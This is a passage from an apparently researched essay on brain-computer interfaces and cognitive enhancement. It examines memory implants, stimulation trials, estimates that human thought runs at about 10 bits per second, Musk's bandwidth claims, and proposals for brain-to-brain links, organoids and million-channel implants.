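Work on the prosthesis has since moved back towards design. In October 2024, USC Viterbi's *Turning Memory Loss into a Distant Memory* summarised tests on 24 patients between 2016 and 2021, with improvements of 11% to 54%, and said the team planned new human studies within one to two years. By March 2026, Song was proposing to record people's brain activity through an ordinary day, along with video and sound. An AI system would match the activity to what they saw and heard, and a device could then recreate the pattern for an event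 that never happened. If the person remembered the event, this would show that the pattern causes the memory rather than merely accompanying it. Song told Ballon that he expected meaningful improvements for some patients within five to ten years. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a 2026 review, described memory implants as "still largely exploratory".

### Faster decisions under conflict

Besides memory, researchers have tried to improve cognitive control, the ability to adjust one's thinking to the situation, for example by holding back an automatic response in favour of a less obvious one. *Deep brain stimulation of the internal capsule enhances human cognitive control* (Widge, Zorowitz and colleagues, 2019) tested this ability in 14 people, 12 with severe depression and two with obsessive-compulsive disorder. To treat their illness, all of them already had electrodes in the internal capsule,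 a bundle of fibres that links the front of the brain to deeper structures.

They had to pick the odd one out of a row of numbers while ignoring an upsetting or exciting picture. On the harder trials, the layout of the numbers suggested the wrong button, which slowed them by 224 milliseconds on average. Participants did the task with their stimulators on and then, at least an hour later, with them off. They were 34 milliseconds faster with stimulation, and their error rate stayed at about 1.7%. Practice cannot explain the difference, since it would have made them faster the second time, when the stimulators were off.

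Stimulation sped up the easy trials as much as the hard ones, so the patients might have become quicker at everything. Results from a second task count against this. Nine of the patients chose between an easy job for a small reward and a harder one for a larger but uncertain reward, then earned the reward by pressing a key repeatedly. With stimulation on, they pressed no faster and took about 66 milliseconds longer to choose. Widge and colleagues thought the patients were deliberating more. That is an improvement only if they chose better, which response times don't measure.

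The same researchers then timed stimulation of this area to respond to lapses in control. In Basu, Yousefi and colleagues' *Closed-loop enhancement and neural decoding of cognitive control in humans* (2021), this closed-loop stimulation changed behaviour more than stimulation delivered regardless of lapses. Zhang and colleagues later found the same advantage for memory.

### Devices that need no surgery

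Devices that work from outside the skull offer the most direct test of enhancement because healthy people can try them. In transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), a battery sends a weak current between electrodes on the scalp. Nautilus' *We've Got News for You About Supercharging Your Brain* (2022) reported tDCS devices on sale for as little as $125.

The article also described a 2019 review by Davide Valeriani, Caterina Cinel and Riccardo Poli of interfaces meant to augment human abilities. Stimulation from outside the skull could temporarily improve spatial memory and working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while we use it. Interfaces that read brain activity from outside the skull had helped people tell shapes apart, follow several moving objects and spot possible threats in a video. Results for decision-making were unimpressive because the signals were too noisy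 unless researchers averaged them over repeated measurements or several users.

Averaging over several users helps a group, but it does not make any one of them a better judge. Even when an individual's score rises, the device may not be the reason. Some Chinese schools have tried headbands that use EEG to monitor pupils' attention. Erler and Müller point out that such a headband might improve attention even if its readings were wrong, because the pupils know that someone is watching. Good trials of these devices therefore need a sham version that feels the same to the wearer.

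*Improving interference control without conflict exposure* (Zeng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) used that kind of control to test neurofeedback, in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it. The system measured blood oxygen in the front of the brain by shining light through the skull. The training aimed to improve people's ability to resist distraction without showing them any distractions. The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to real feedback and 25 to a sham. Neither the participants nor the people assessing them knew who was in which group.

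An interface adapts to its user's brain, but the brain also has to learn to control the interface. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Nagarajan, 2026) cites a 2026 study in *Nature Neuroscience* by Erica Busch, Nicholas Turk-Browne and colleagues, which found that users gain control through structured changes in their neural activity. People have to learn to use a device before it can help them think, but better control of the device is not a general improvement in thinking unless the learning also helps with other tasks.

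### From a test score to better thinking

Psychologists call this kind of carry-over transfer, and it is the largest gap in the evidence. A person who recalls half a word more from a 12-word list may be no better at following an argument or learning a language. Erler and Müller distinguish broad enhancements, which improve something like memory or general intelligence, from narrow ones. The memory implants aim at a broad ability, but the experiments measured it with word lists and pictures. None of the implant studies tested whether patients could solve harder problems. Song told Ballon that laboratory tasks simplify memory, whereas in real life the place, time and content of an event are intertwined.

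Nagarajan describes how people could score well with an interface while learning less. If it adapts to make a task quick and easy, they may put in less effort. Researchers can check for this by measuring performance again after reducing or removing the help. An implant that stayed on for life could be useful without passing that test, but its benefits would still have to extend beyond the task engineers tuned it for.

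The devices may also help these patients more than they would help healthy people. Epilepsy often damages memory, and depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder involve poor cognitive control. A device can help by correcting these problems, but a healthy brain may have nothing comparable to correct. The small gains among patients with better memories are consistent with this.

The studies were also small, with eight to 50 patients each. Small studies produce erratic results, and if researchers and journals favour the successes, the published average will be too high, a problem called publication bias. For example, Widge and colleagues reported in 2019 that researchers had completed five blinded, sham-controlled trials of psychiatric brain stimulation. Two had met their main goal, two had failed, and one remained unpublished.

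Stimulation can also impair the ability it is meant to improve, or a different one. *Reporting Guidelines and Issues to Consider for Using Intracranial Brain Stimulation* lists several studies in which stimulating the hippocampus or nearby tissue made memory worse, and others in which memory improved. The trade-off is clearer in Parkinson's disease, where stimulating a small structure called the subthalamic nucleus relieves the movement symptoms. *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* reports that this stimulation can worsen performance on the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in while ignoring the word itself. In two of three studies using a similar task, patients made more mistakes in their fastest responses when stimulation was on. Researchers who test only the ability they hope to improve would miss impairments like these.

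### Nobody has built one for enhancement

Defenders of enhancement can accept these results and still argue that the experiments were not a fair test. Doctors placed the electrodes to find seizures. In the 2024 prosthesis study, the equipment could stimulate at most 16 sites per patient, and the hospitalized patients had time for only a few sessions. Nautilus noted that surgeons implant electrodes only in patients under clinical care, and that regulators were unlikely to approve them for healthy people soon. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) accordingly discusses implants for enhancement as a future possibility.

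The logic of the reply is sound. Failing to find something is evidence against its existence only to the extent that we would have expected to find it by now if it existed. Suppose that implants could make healthy people much better at thinking, but that there was only a 5% chance that anyone would have demonstrated it by 2026, because hardly anyone has been allowed to try. The chance of seeing no demonstration would then be 95% if enhancement is possible and 100% if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the lack of a demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of enhancement by 0.95, so someone who began at even odds would move from 50% to about 49%.

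The reply is weaker for devices worn on the scalp, because researchers have tested those on healthy people and the improvements in memory were temporary. It also doesn't overturn the finding by Zhang and colleagues that closed-loop stimulation through implants did little or nothing for patients who already remembered fairly well. That is direct evidence, though from only 18 sessions, against expecting much from a device that returns the brain to states in which it already works well, but not against one that would give the brain something it never had.

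## Would a faster connection make a person think faster?

Musk's argument for merging assumes that the brain is already fast and that slow hands and voices hold it back, so it doesn't need a device that improves the brain. But researchers have measured how quickly people make deliberate choices, memorise things and understand what they read, and the rates are roughly 5 to 50 bits per second. Fingers and voices can already deliver information at rates within that range.

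### Ten bits per second

The best-known estimate comes from the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024). *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* uses nearly a century of measurements to calculate how much uncertainty people's actions resolve each second. It counts only differences that matter to the task. For a typist, that includes which key is hit but not millisecond differences in timing, because they don't change the text.

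An advanced typist copying a manuscript produces 120 words per minute, or two per second. The number of keys on the keyboard would give far too high an estimate of the information in each keystroke, because English is so predictable that readers can often guess the next letter. Given the text so far, each character carries only about one bit. The typist's rate is therefore:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

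Typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

Slow fingers might explain that result, but they can't explain the results for perception. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, Tommy Cherry spent about 5.5 seconds studying the cube. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at about 11.8 bits per second, before he began to solve it. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in many other activities:

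| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising 1,467 binary digits in five minutes | 5 |
| Placing pieces in the video game Tetris | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving the forearm rapidly between targets | 10 to 12 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising drawings of objects | 30 to 50 |

The figure of ten bits per second is a loose rounding of estimates that span a factor of ten. The highest estimate comes from a very short burst, in which people saw 16 drawings for half a second and most could name two of them. If each name is a choice among 1,000 common nouns, it carries about 10 bits, so two names make 20 bits in half a second. The reading estimate assumes a fast reader. At 238 words per minute, a typical speed for non-fiction, the same method gives about 20 bits per second.

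The senses take in far more information than behaviour expresses. Each of the six million cone cells in a human eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion for the whole eye. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion and compare it with 10 bits per second for behaviour, a ratio of 100 million to one. The gap would still be huge if the true rate of behaviour were 50 bits per second.

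Sign languages also suggest that the limit isn't in the body. Hands are much bigger and slower than tongues, but *Professional or Amateur?* notes that signers produce about two signs per second, roughly the rate at which speakers produce three-syllable words. It adds that interpreters can translate between sign and speech as people talk. In an interview for The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister said that neither the fingers nor the larynx was a tight bottleneck.

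Nobody knows what limits the speed of human thought. People can follow only one train of thought at a time, though the brain seems to have more neurons than that requires. One simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons reproduces many features of simple decisions, and the prefrontal cortex, which helps us plan and decide, has about a billion. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, said in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit. He may be right, but without knowing what causes the limit, it is hard to be confident that it is permanent.

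### Why speech scores higher

Speech carries about 39 bits of information per second, according to a well-known estimate. For *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) recorded 170 people reading the same 15 short texts aloud in 17 languages. They counted syllables per second, leaving out pauses longer than 150 milliseconds. They used large collections of written words to estimate how hard it is to predict each syllable from the one before it.

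The information per syllable ranges from about 5 bits in Basque to 8 in Vietnamese. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable talk faster, so the rate of information is close to 39 bits per second in every language.

This is nearly four times the typing figure, mainly because Coupé and colleagues ignored most of the clues that listeners use. Their method looks back only one syllable and never past the start of a word. After "she stirred milk into her", most listeners would half expect "coffee" or "tea", but the method treats the next word as if nothing had come before it. The one-bit-per-character estimate takes the earlier text into account. By that measure, a talk at 160 words per minute, with five characters per word, carries about 13 bits per second (160 × 5 ÷ 60). The simpler measure made sense for comparing languages, because Coupé and colleagues had only lists of word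 frequencies for several of them, but it overstates how much a speaker tells a listener who is following the conversation.

In September 2026, Musk put the human peak at 100 bits per second, according to 每经网. That is higher than any of these estimates. To show how slow human communication is, he has also said that people average less than one bit per second over a whole day, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. But if someone can type at 10 bits per second and averages less than one, typing speed isn't what limits them for most of the day.

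### Movement without deliberation

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, thinks the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), he called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. He and a colleague, Pruszynski, later published a comment making this objection. According to the summary in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), they argued that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information.

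In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, the head of Paradromics, estimates how much information it takes to describe the body's changing posture crudely. He takes 14 major groups of joints, allows each only 10 positions and updates them 10 times a second, which gives 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. This is an upper limit, since joints move together and one position largely predicts the next, but it shows that a movement involves much more information than the decision to make it.

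Zheng and Meister had already answered a similar objection, that the eyes may feed the brain a great deal of information that we cannot report but that still shapes its wiring. They considered kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. The kittens saw only about 40 of the usual 180 degrees of orientation. Even if their brains had learned this perfectly, they would have gained only log₂ (180 ÷ 40), or about two bits, over their whole upbringing. This is a good reply about what the brain learns from its surroundings, but it doesn't address the moment-to-moment control of muscles.

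Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection therefore holds against any claim that everything a person does runs at 10 bits per second. It gives much less support to the argument for merging, which is about thinking and communicating. People don't need to send an AI the adjustments that keep them upright. A fast link to the motor system would matter to someone controlling a robotic body, however, because spoken commands would leave most of the movement to the machine.

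### More electrodes, faster minds?

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026), the fullest examination of the bandwidth argument so far, separates three things that people call bandwidth: how many neural signals an interface can record or change, how many brain states a decoder can tell apart, and how fast a person can use, confirm and express information. Advocates often assume that if engineers increase the number of signals a thousandfold, the person's speed will rise with it. Jiang, a biomedical engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, calls this the "BCI I/O (input/output) myth".

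An implant may need to record data quickly even when the person's message is slow. Angle compares an implant to a police camera that reads number plates. A plate has only a few characters, but a camera with eight pixels could not read it. Similarly, a decoder may need millions of bits of neural data to recover a 10-bit choice. Jiang agrees, and expects more electrodes to make interfaces more accurate and reliable, but he doubts that people will form new intentions any faster.

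One of his reasons is that much of the complexity of behaviour lies in carrying out a decision rather than making it. To turn one face of a Rubik's cube, a person has to position the fingers, steady the grip and correct the movement by touch. All of this carries out a single choice, and practised routines, the spinal cord and the cube's own mechanism handle most of it. A device that turned the faces would save effort, but the player would still have to decide which face to turn next.

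Another reason comes from evolution. Mammal brains have grown several thousandfold, but their electrical rhythms have hardly changed speed. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that muscles may determine this speed, since their basic proteins are much the same in all mammals. Jiang infers that forming intentions orders of magnitude faster than the body can act on them would require timing that the brain did not evolve for. This is suggestive, but a brain that evolved to keep time with muscles might still run somewhat faster without them.

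His strongest argument concerns consent. A decoder with access to more of the brain will pick up words the user considered and rejected, and actions they prepared and then cancelled. A brain state counts as something the person has said only when they select or approve it. Good prediction can reduce the number of approvals, as autocomplete saves keystrokes, but a decoder that picks up more unfinished thoughts also gives the user more to check.

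Jiang's paper is a theoretical essay with no new data. The main gap in the evidence, which Jiang acknowledges, is that every existing estimate comes from people using their natural bodies and ways of communicating on fixed tasks. People could have a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that none of these tasks reveals, and he calls its size an empirical question. The cube and card results make a very fast stream less likely because those tasks involve little movement, but the tasks still depend on eyes and memory. Neuralink's cursor users bypass their muscles and have reached about the same rates as people with a mouse. However, they steered the cursor by attempting or imagining movements, so the test could not have revealed a faster stream of ideas.

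### The case for a megabit

On the podcast in August 2024, Musk predicted that users would reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and "maybe" a megabit (one million bits) per second in five years. A megabit per second is nearly 90,000 times Neuralink's record with a cursor. The company's implant can already transmit about that much raw data, but Musk compared his figure with typing and speaking, so he meant how fast a person communicates. At one bit per character, a megabit per second would be 200,000 words every second, or about two novels.

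No one has two novels' worth of words to say each second, so the strongest argument for Musk's forecast is that people would send something other than words. He described speech as very lossy compression, in which the speaker reduces a concept to a few syllables and the listener tries to rebuild it. A direct link might carry the concept with less loss.

There is good evidence that putting a thought into words loses detail. Xie and Alanwar describe a word as an index into a table that speaker and listener share. The word "car" takes a few bytes and a photograph of a car takes a few hundred thousand, and the word leaves out everything that makes one imagined car different from another. People's tables also differ more than they realise. In one study Xie and Alanwar cite, a group of 100 people had between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for a common noun such as "penguin", and each person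 assumed that others shared their own. Putting something into words can also damage the memory of it. In a replication across 22 laboratories, people who described a face 20 minutes after seeing it were 16 percentage points less likely to pick it out of a line-up later.

An architect with such an interface might show a client the staircase she has in mind instead of describing it. She might also send an AI half-formed intentions, such as a sense that the staircase is too heavy. The AI could turn these into sketches, and she could reject the bad ones at a glance. Since people recognise objects faster than they type, this could speed up her work, perhaps severalfold.

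The case for a much larger gain depends on how much detail the architect has in mind. Zheng and Meister point out that we see sharply only at the centre of our gaze, but feel we see the whole scene sharply because we find detail wherever we look. They think we make the same mistake about thoughts, feeling as if we were thinking all of the thousand things we could think in the next second. They call this "the Musk illusion" and predict that Musk would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits per second, no faster than by telephone. If they are right, an AI might turn the architect's brain activity into an image of a finished staircase containing millions of bits, but the AI would have supplied most of them.

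Musk also accepts that compressing an idea into a few words may force people to work out what is essential, and he thinks faster communication would probably make them more verbose. He compared this to software, which has grown bloated as computers have gained memory, though people still prefer computers with more memory.

### Getting information in

Musk's argument is mostly about output, because people already take in words faster than they produce them. A typical person reads 238 words per minute, about four times as fast as a good touch typist types. Musk listens to podcasts at one and a half or two times normal speed. Speed readers can reach 700 words per minute, but they understand less, so the limit is comprehension rather than the screen. A person with an implant that sent text straight to the visual cortex would still have to make sense of it. Angle, who sells implants, agrees that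 more sensory input is unlikely to make people think faster.

Loading knowledge without reading it would avoid this limit, and the amount of data need not be a problem. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would take in less than four gigabytes. A device sending a megabit per second could transmit all of that in under nine hours.

Neuroscientists generally think that the brain stores memories in the strengths of its connections, of which there are about 100 trillion. To add a fact through a device, engineers would have to know which connections to change in that particular brain and by how much, and then change them without damaging what they already store. Today's electrodes make groups of neurons fire, which can strengthen or weaken connections over time, but engineers can't use them to set the strength of specific connections.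 Even the hippocampal prosthesis is only meant to help patients store pictures they are already looking at.

Researchers understand the eye's signals comparatively well, but writing information into even the eye has been hard. According to Zheng and Meister, after decades of work on electrode arrays that stimulate the retina, every patient who received one was still legally blind. Writing a chemistry lesson into the brain would be much harder than writing a flash of light, because what a person knows about "acid" depends on everything else they know.

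Different brains may share part of the format. Xie and Alanwar cite a study in which speakers of English, Chinese and French heard the same story, and their brain activity fitted a common set of conceptual dimensions. That offers some hope of translating between brains, but finding a shared pattern in recordings is much easier than creating a lasting memory.

Skills present a further problem because they depend on more than the facts stored in the brain. Jiang argues that a pattern copied from one pianist's cortex would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscle control, sense of touch and habits of correcting mistakes. He thinks that stimulation might speed up practice by giving richer feedback or guiding changes in the brain, but that learners would still have to practise. He leaves open whether a device could write facts and abstract concepts directly.

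### Speeding up one part of a task

We can use Amdahl's law to estimate how much faster a person would work with a perfect output device. Computer engineers use this law to calculate how much faster a machine will run when they speed up one of its components.

Let a task take one unit of time, and let *p* be the share of it that the new device speeds up, by a factor of *s*. The rest still takes 1 − *p*, and the improved part now takes *p* ÷ *s*. The whole task therefore speeds up by:

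speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

As *s* grows, the term *p* ÷ *s* shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *p*), however fast the device becomes.

A memo that needs nine minutes of thinking and one minute of typing has a *p* of 0.1. Typing ten times faster cuts the total from 10 minutes to 9.1. Instant output cuts it to nine, which makes the writer about 1.11 times as fast. Going from a tenfold improvement to a megabit per second therefore saves at most six more seconds. If the writer normally types while thinking, faster output saves even less time.

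The same law shows why implants matter so much to people who are paralysed. If the memo is 60 words long, Casey Harrell would have needed almost nine minutes to communicate it at his old speed of under 7 words per minute. With his implant, at 56 words per minute, he needs just over one. If he also spends nine minutes thinking, his total falls from about 18 minutes to about 10. Most of the possible gain comes from reaching ordinary speed, which healthy people already have.

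Musk could reply that some of the nine minutes of thinking is spent finding words. He told the podcast that a lot of what neurons do is reduce concepts to words or keystrokes, and a direct link might make that unnecessary. If finding the words took three of the nine minutes, removing both that and the typing would leave six, and the writer would be about 1.7 times as fast. For a person to become ten times as fast, wording and typing together would have to take up at least 90% of the job. That might be true of someone dictating a long description of a picture they can see clearly in their mind, but it is unlikely for someone trying to prove a theorem or decide whether to close a factory, who spends most of the time not yet knowing what to say.

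A device that doubled the writer's thinking speed but not their typing speed would cut the time for the memo to five and a half minutes. That 45% saving is more than four times the saving from instant output.

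## What would it take to enlarge the mind itself?

To double a person's thinking speed, a device would have to change how the brain works or add something to it. Stimulation from outside the skull has given healthy people only temporary gains, and nobody has put an implant in a healthy person to make them more intelligent, so larger changes are mostly still proposals. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who has compared many ways of making people much better at hard problems, doubts that most implants would help. A more hopeful 2026 sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong argues that several kinds of enhancement mainly need better hardware.

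### More connections within one brain

The brain's white matter is made up of long nerve fibres, called axons, with fatty sheaths that speed up their signals. According to Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), white matter takes up about a tenth of a rodent's brain and half of a human's. He infers that fast communication between distant regions matters for intelligence, and that human brains have run out of room for more of it.

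Wires between brain regions might take up less space. *Prosthetic connectivity* (Benson-Tilsen, 2022) suggests placing recording electrodes in one region and stimulating electrodes in another. Whenever a neuron fired near a recording electrode, the device would stimulate neurons in the other region. It would do no computing, and the neurons would have to learn to use the new signals. Benson-Tilsen prefers this to putting a computer between the regions because nobody knows how to write a program whose output would help a brain think.

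More than 200 million axons already connect the two halves of the brain. Benson-Tilsen guesses that a major improvement in problem-solving would take over a million new connections, about 0.5% of that number. He thinks tens of thousands might be enough between regions that have almost no direct contact now, because a small addition would matter more there. For example, a device could send activity from the prefrontal cortex to the visual cortex, so that the circuits that find patterns in a scene could be used to search for patterns in a person's thoughts.

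He also lists reasons this might fail. The adult brain may already have more long-range connections than it can use, or its neurons may already be working near their limit. The visual cortex might not provide any information that the thinking regions don't already have. Electrodes only deliver pulses, which makes them crude substitutes for synapses, the junctions between neurons. A synapse can quieten the next neuron as well as excite it, and the receiving neuron often sends signals back, which may be important for learning.

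### Linking two brains

Benson-Tilsen thinks a link between two people might bring benefits with about a hundred times fewer connections, and he considers it worth trying for that reason alone. But he doubts that two linked people would solve much deeper problems than two people talking. The LessWrong sequence is far more optimistic. Its post *Telepathy Is (Algorithmically) Easy* calls thought-sharing the easiest way to amplify intelligence once the hardware exists. Its author expects to be able, with a mathematician's help, to learn most of modern algebraic topology in a week instead of a year.

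The plan is to use speech to teach people a faster form of communication. Each person first trains separately, wearing a virtual-reality headset and a suit that produces sensations of touch, while a neural network learns how these experiences appear in their brain activity and how to recreate that activity by stimulation. The network then spends a few months learning to predict what the person is about to say or write, starting one second ahead and working up to ten or more. The author thinks the plan is most likely to fail at this step.

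Engineers then connect two people through a shared translation program, and each person controls when to send and receive. At first the messages are weak and garbled, so the pair talk constantly to correct them. In the author's example, one person sends the structure of paraxanthine, a molecule the body makes from caffeine, and the other takes it for caffeine itself. The sender explains which part differs, and they try again. The author expects that after about four months the link will outperform speech and the pair will make most of their corrections over it.

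The author gives this outcome, or a better one, a 55% chance and thinks that otherwise the link would fail entirely. In the best 10% of cases, the two people would be better described as one mind after about a year. The main danger is psychosis, since thoughts arriving from outside could feel like hallucinations. The author is 75% confident that safeguards would prevent this at first and, if they did, 80% confident that they would also prevent a slower, learned form. That gives a 60% chance of avoiding both. If the psychiatric risk is independent of whether the link works, the chance of a working link without psychosis is about one in three. The author also gives a group of ten a 30% chance of taking an action decisive enough to end the danger from AI. For all these estimates, the author assumes that the hardware already exists.

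The evidence for the plan is weaker than the author first thought. This version of the plan was supposed to rely only on methods that scientists had replicated by mid-2026. When a commenter asked whether predicting speech seconds in advance was one of them, the author said it was and cited a study with 45% accuracy for upcoming speech and 68% for speech as it happened. The commenter replied that the 68% came from a much easier test, in which the decoder only had to identify which of ten short phrases the participant had been told to say. The author agreed, having confused this decoder with another in the same study that recognised speech sounds. A correct choice among ten phrases conveys at most 3.3 bits, whereas a new ten-word sentence conveys about 50 bits at one bit per character.

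The author still expects more electrodes to solve the problem, and speech decoders have handled larger vocabularies well. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* reports that Pat Bennett's decoder had an error rate of 9.1% with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% with 125,000 words. Casey Harrell's decoder, described in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, later made far fewer errors with a vocabulary of the same size. But Bennett and Harrell were already trying to say the words. The brain does prepare words before a person says them, and *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words* (Krasa, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) studied this process in two people with speech implants. However, a sentence that someone will say in ten seconds may not exist anywhere in the brain yet, and if it doesn't, no number of electrodes could read it.

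Putting a thought into another person's mind is a further problem. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review, describes recordings from the motor cortex of four people in which hearing, imagining and attempting a word produced related patterns. This is encouraging for building a device that translates thoughts, but how well a decoder for one of these activities works on another depends on which neurons it uses and what the person is doing. Even if engineers could read a mathematician's brain perfectly, they would not learn from it how to make someone else understand the theorem.

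### Extra working memory

With more working memory, people could keep more of a problem in mind at once. The sequence's proposal for extending it relies on a theory that the brain combines ideas into a single item when the neurons representing them fire in a shared rhythm. When someone imagines running through a wood with a dog, separate groups of neurons represent the dog, the running and the light through the trees. On this theory, their shared rhythm marks them as one item, much as a radio station's frequency separates its signal from others. An implant could find the item by its rhythm, without decoding what it represents, then save the pattern and play it back later.

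The author hoped this would greatly increase the number of items a person could hold at once, but then found a physical obstacle. Two rhythms with nearly the same frequency are hard to tell apart until they have run for a while. In the author's simulation, with rhythms of 20 to 40 cycles per second, a receiver could separate about six items in a tenth of a second. The number grew only in proportion to the time available, so separating 60 would take a second. If the brain works this way, people can't have both a much larger working memory and instant access to everything in it.

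A device could still store thoughts for later, but the user would have to ask for them or the software would have to guess when they had become useful again. The author is about 30% confident that this alone would be extremely productive. The proposal, however, depends on a stronger version of the rhythm theory than the author has seen from the researchers who study it.

Benson-Tilsen had earlier imagined a simpler device with a record button and a playback button. He warned that the electrodes might capture too little of a thought to recreate it, and that the same pattern of brain activity might not mean the same thing later. People who control a cursor through a brain-computer interface already have to recalibrate their decoders as signals drift, and a saved thought would have to stay usable far longer than one session.

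### Learning during sleep

During rest, the brain repeats some of its earlier activity. Scientists think this replay helps turn experiences into lasting memories and skills, and implants have let them look for it in people. In a study described by Science Friday, two paralysed people played a game like Simon, in which players repeat a sequence of button presses, and then rested or napped while the researchers kept recording. Harvard Magazine (2022) reported that researchers had confirmed replay in the human motor cortex during sleep with the help of a BrainGate participant.

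The sequence proposes choosing what the brain replays. Konkoly and colleagues have already done this crudely. They had people play harmonicas with their noses and compete at blowing bubbles, and paired each task with a sound. Playing one of the sounds during REM sleep influenced which task people dreamed about. An implant could do this more precisely by recording what was in someone's working memory during an important lesson and reactivating it that night.

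The author guesses that skills would consolidate 3 to 20 times faster, but isn't sure that consolidation is what limits people. Replay can also run backwards or out of order, perhaps because the brain is working out which actions led to which results, and a device that imposed a fixed order might interfere. The author would therefore reactivate only the basic memory and let the brain handle the rest of the replay.

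If this worked, a trainee might become a good surgeon in two years instead of ten. That would be valuable, but it wouldn't necessarily make anyone better than today's best surgeons.

### More brain tissue

Another approach is to add neurons. Benson-Tilsen considers growing more than 100 million in a laboratory and transplanting them. The cortex has about 16 billion, so 100 million would add less than 1%. Researchers have tried smaller transplants to treat brain damage, and there is some evidence that organoids, small clumps of lab-grown human brain tissue, can connect with the brains of mice. But nobody can yet grow high-quality neurons in bulk, and the new cells might not arrange themselves usefully. Space inside the skull is also limited. Keeping the tissue outside and wiring it to the brain would solve that problem, but without a blood supply or a substitute for one, organoids stop growing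 at about 5 millimetres.

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, argued that adding brain organoids has an advantage over connecting machines. In Kitamura's model, a brain has processing capacity Φ, and an organoid or a machine can add any amount to it. A person truly consents to a decision only if the processing that settles it happens in their own brain, and the information they exchange with a machine can't exceed Φ. A more powerful machine therefore doesn't increase how much a person can truly consent to, but an organoid does because it counts as part of the brain.

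The result depends on that last assumption, because a closely integrated machine would also raise the limit if it counted as part of the person. In the model, organoids can also grow without limit, which is far beyond what anyone can do now.

The LessWrong sequence suggests simulating the extra neurons instead. An AI system would read signals from the cortex and send back the signals that extra tissue there would have sent. The simulated neurons would have to learn the same way real ones do, but neuroscientists do not agree on the rule by which neurons adjust their connections. According to the sequence, the rule may turn out to be simple but will be very hard to find, and a system trained with the wrong one wouldn't make anyone superintelligent. Engineers could adjust or remove the simulation more easily than a transplant, although the living neurons would by then have adapted to it.

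### From thousands of connections to millions

Today's implants have far too few channels for most of these proposals. By the sequence's count, Synchron's implant, which sits in a blood vessel, has 16 channels, Neuralink's has about 1,000, and Paradromics's has about 1,600. Precision Neuroscience's implant, a thin film on the brain's surface, has about 4,000. Benson-Tilsen's million channels would be about 250 times as many as Precision's. The sequence's author wants a few hundred million, so that the device can communicate with the brain in something like the brain's own signals.

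Building more of the same hardware would not work. The table shows what would happen if today's designs grew in proportion. The data figures are scaled up from the output of Neuralink's N1. The others are illustrations based on the assumptions that each channel uses five millionths of a watt and each electrode kills ten neurons.

| | 1,000 channels | 1 million | 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data per second | 200 million bits | 200 billion bits | 60 trillion bits |
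| Power | 0.005 watts | 5 watts | 1,500 watts |
| Neurons killed | 10,000 | 10 million | 3 billion |

Three billion neurons would be nearly a fifth of the cortex. Ten deaths per electrode is only an assumption, but Benson-Tilsen says current electrodes kill more neurons than they record, and he calls the number killed for each one recorded the "butcher number". Even a million connections might do too much damage, especially if concentrated in a few important regions. Finer, more flexible electrodes would help, as would keeping them on the surface, but surface electrodes have more trouble detecting individual cells deeper down.

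Heat is a problem because the whole brain runs on only about 20 watts, and warming it by even a degree or two can be harmful. Heat already limits research devices. Neuropixels Ultra, a probe for animal experiments, has about 6,100 recording sites but can use only 384 at a time, which the sequence attributes to heat. Chips will become more efficient, but at 300 million channels they would have to use about a hundredth of the assumed power to stay below the brain's own consumption.

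Compressing the data to show only whether each channel had detected a spike in each millisecond would cut the output of 300 million channels from 60 trillion bits per second to 300 billion. That is still 300,000 times what the N1 can send over Bluetooth. The sequence therefore predicts that the device would need several optical fibres, an external power supply and probably a pump to carry fluid between the skull and a radiator.

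These cables and pipes would pass permanently through the skin, creating a risk of infection. Harrell's implant also needs a permanent opening in the skin, but it lets him hold a conversation. The author would be very surprised if the FDA approved anything similar for healthy people who wanted to be smarter.

### Ultrasound and living implants

Merge Labs hopes to reach many more neurons without putting electrodes in the brain. Its founders told Core Memory that they would start with ultrasound, which can travel many centimetres into the brain and distinguish details a tenth of a millimetre across. Ultrasound on its own mainly detects changes in blood flow, which lag behind the firing of neurons. Merge therefore wants to add proteins that make neurons' activity visible to ultrasound. Ultrasound might also be able to change neural activity, which would let the same device write as well as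 read.

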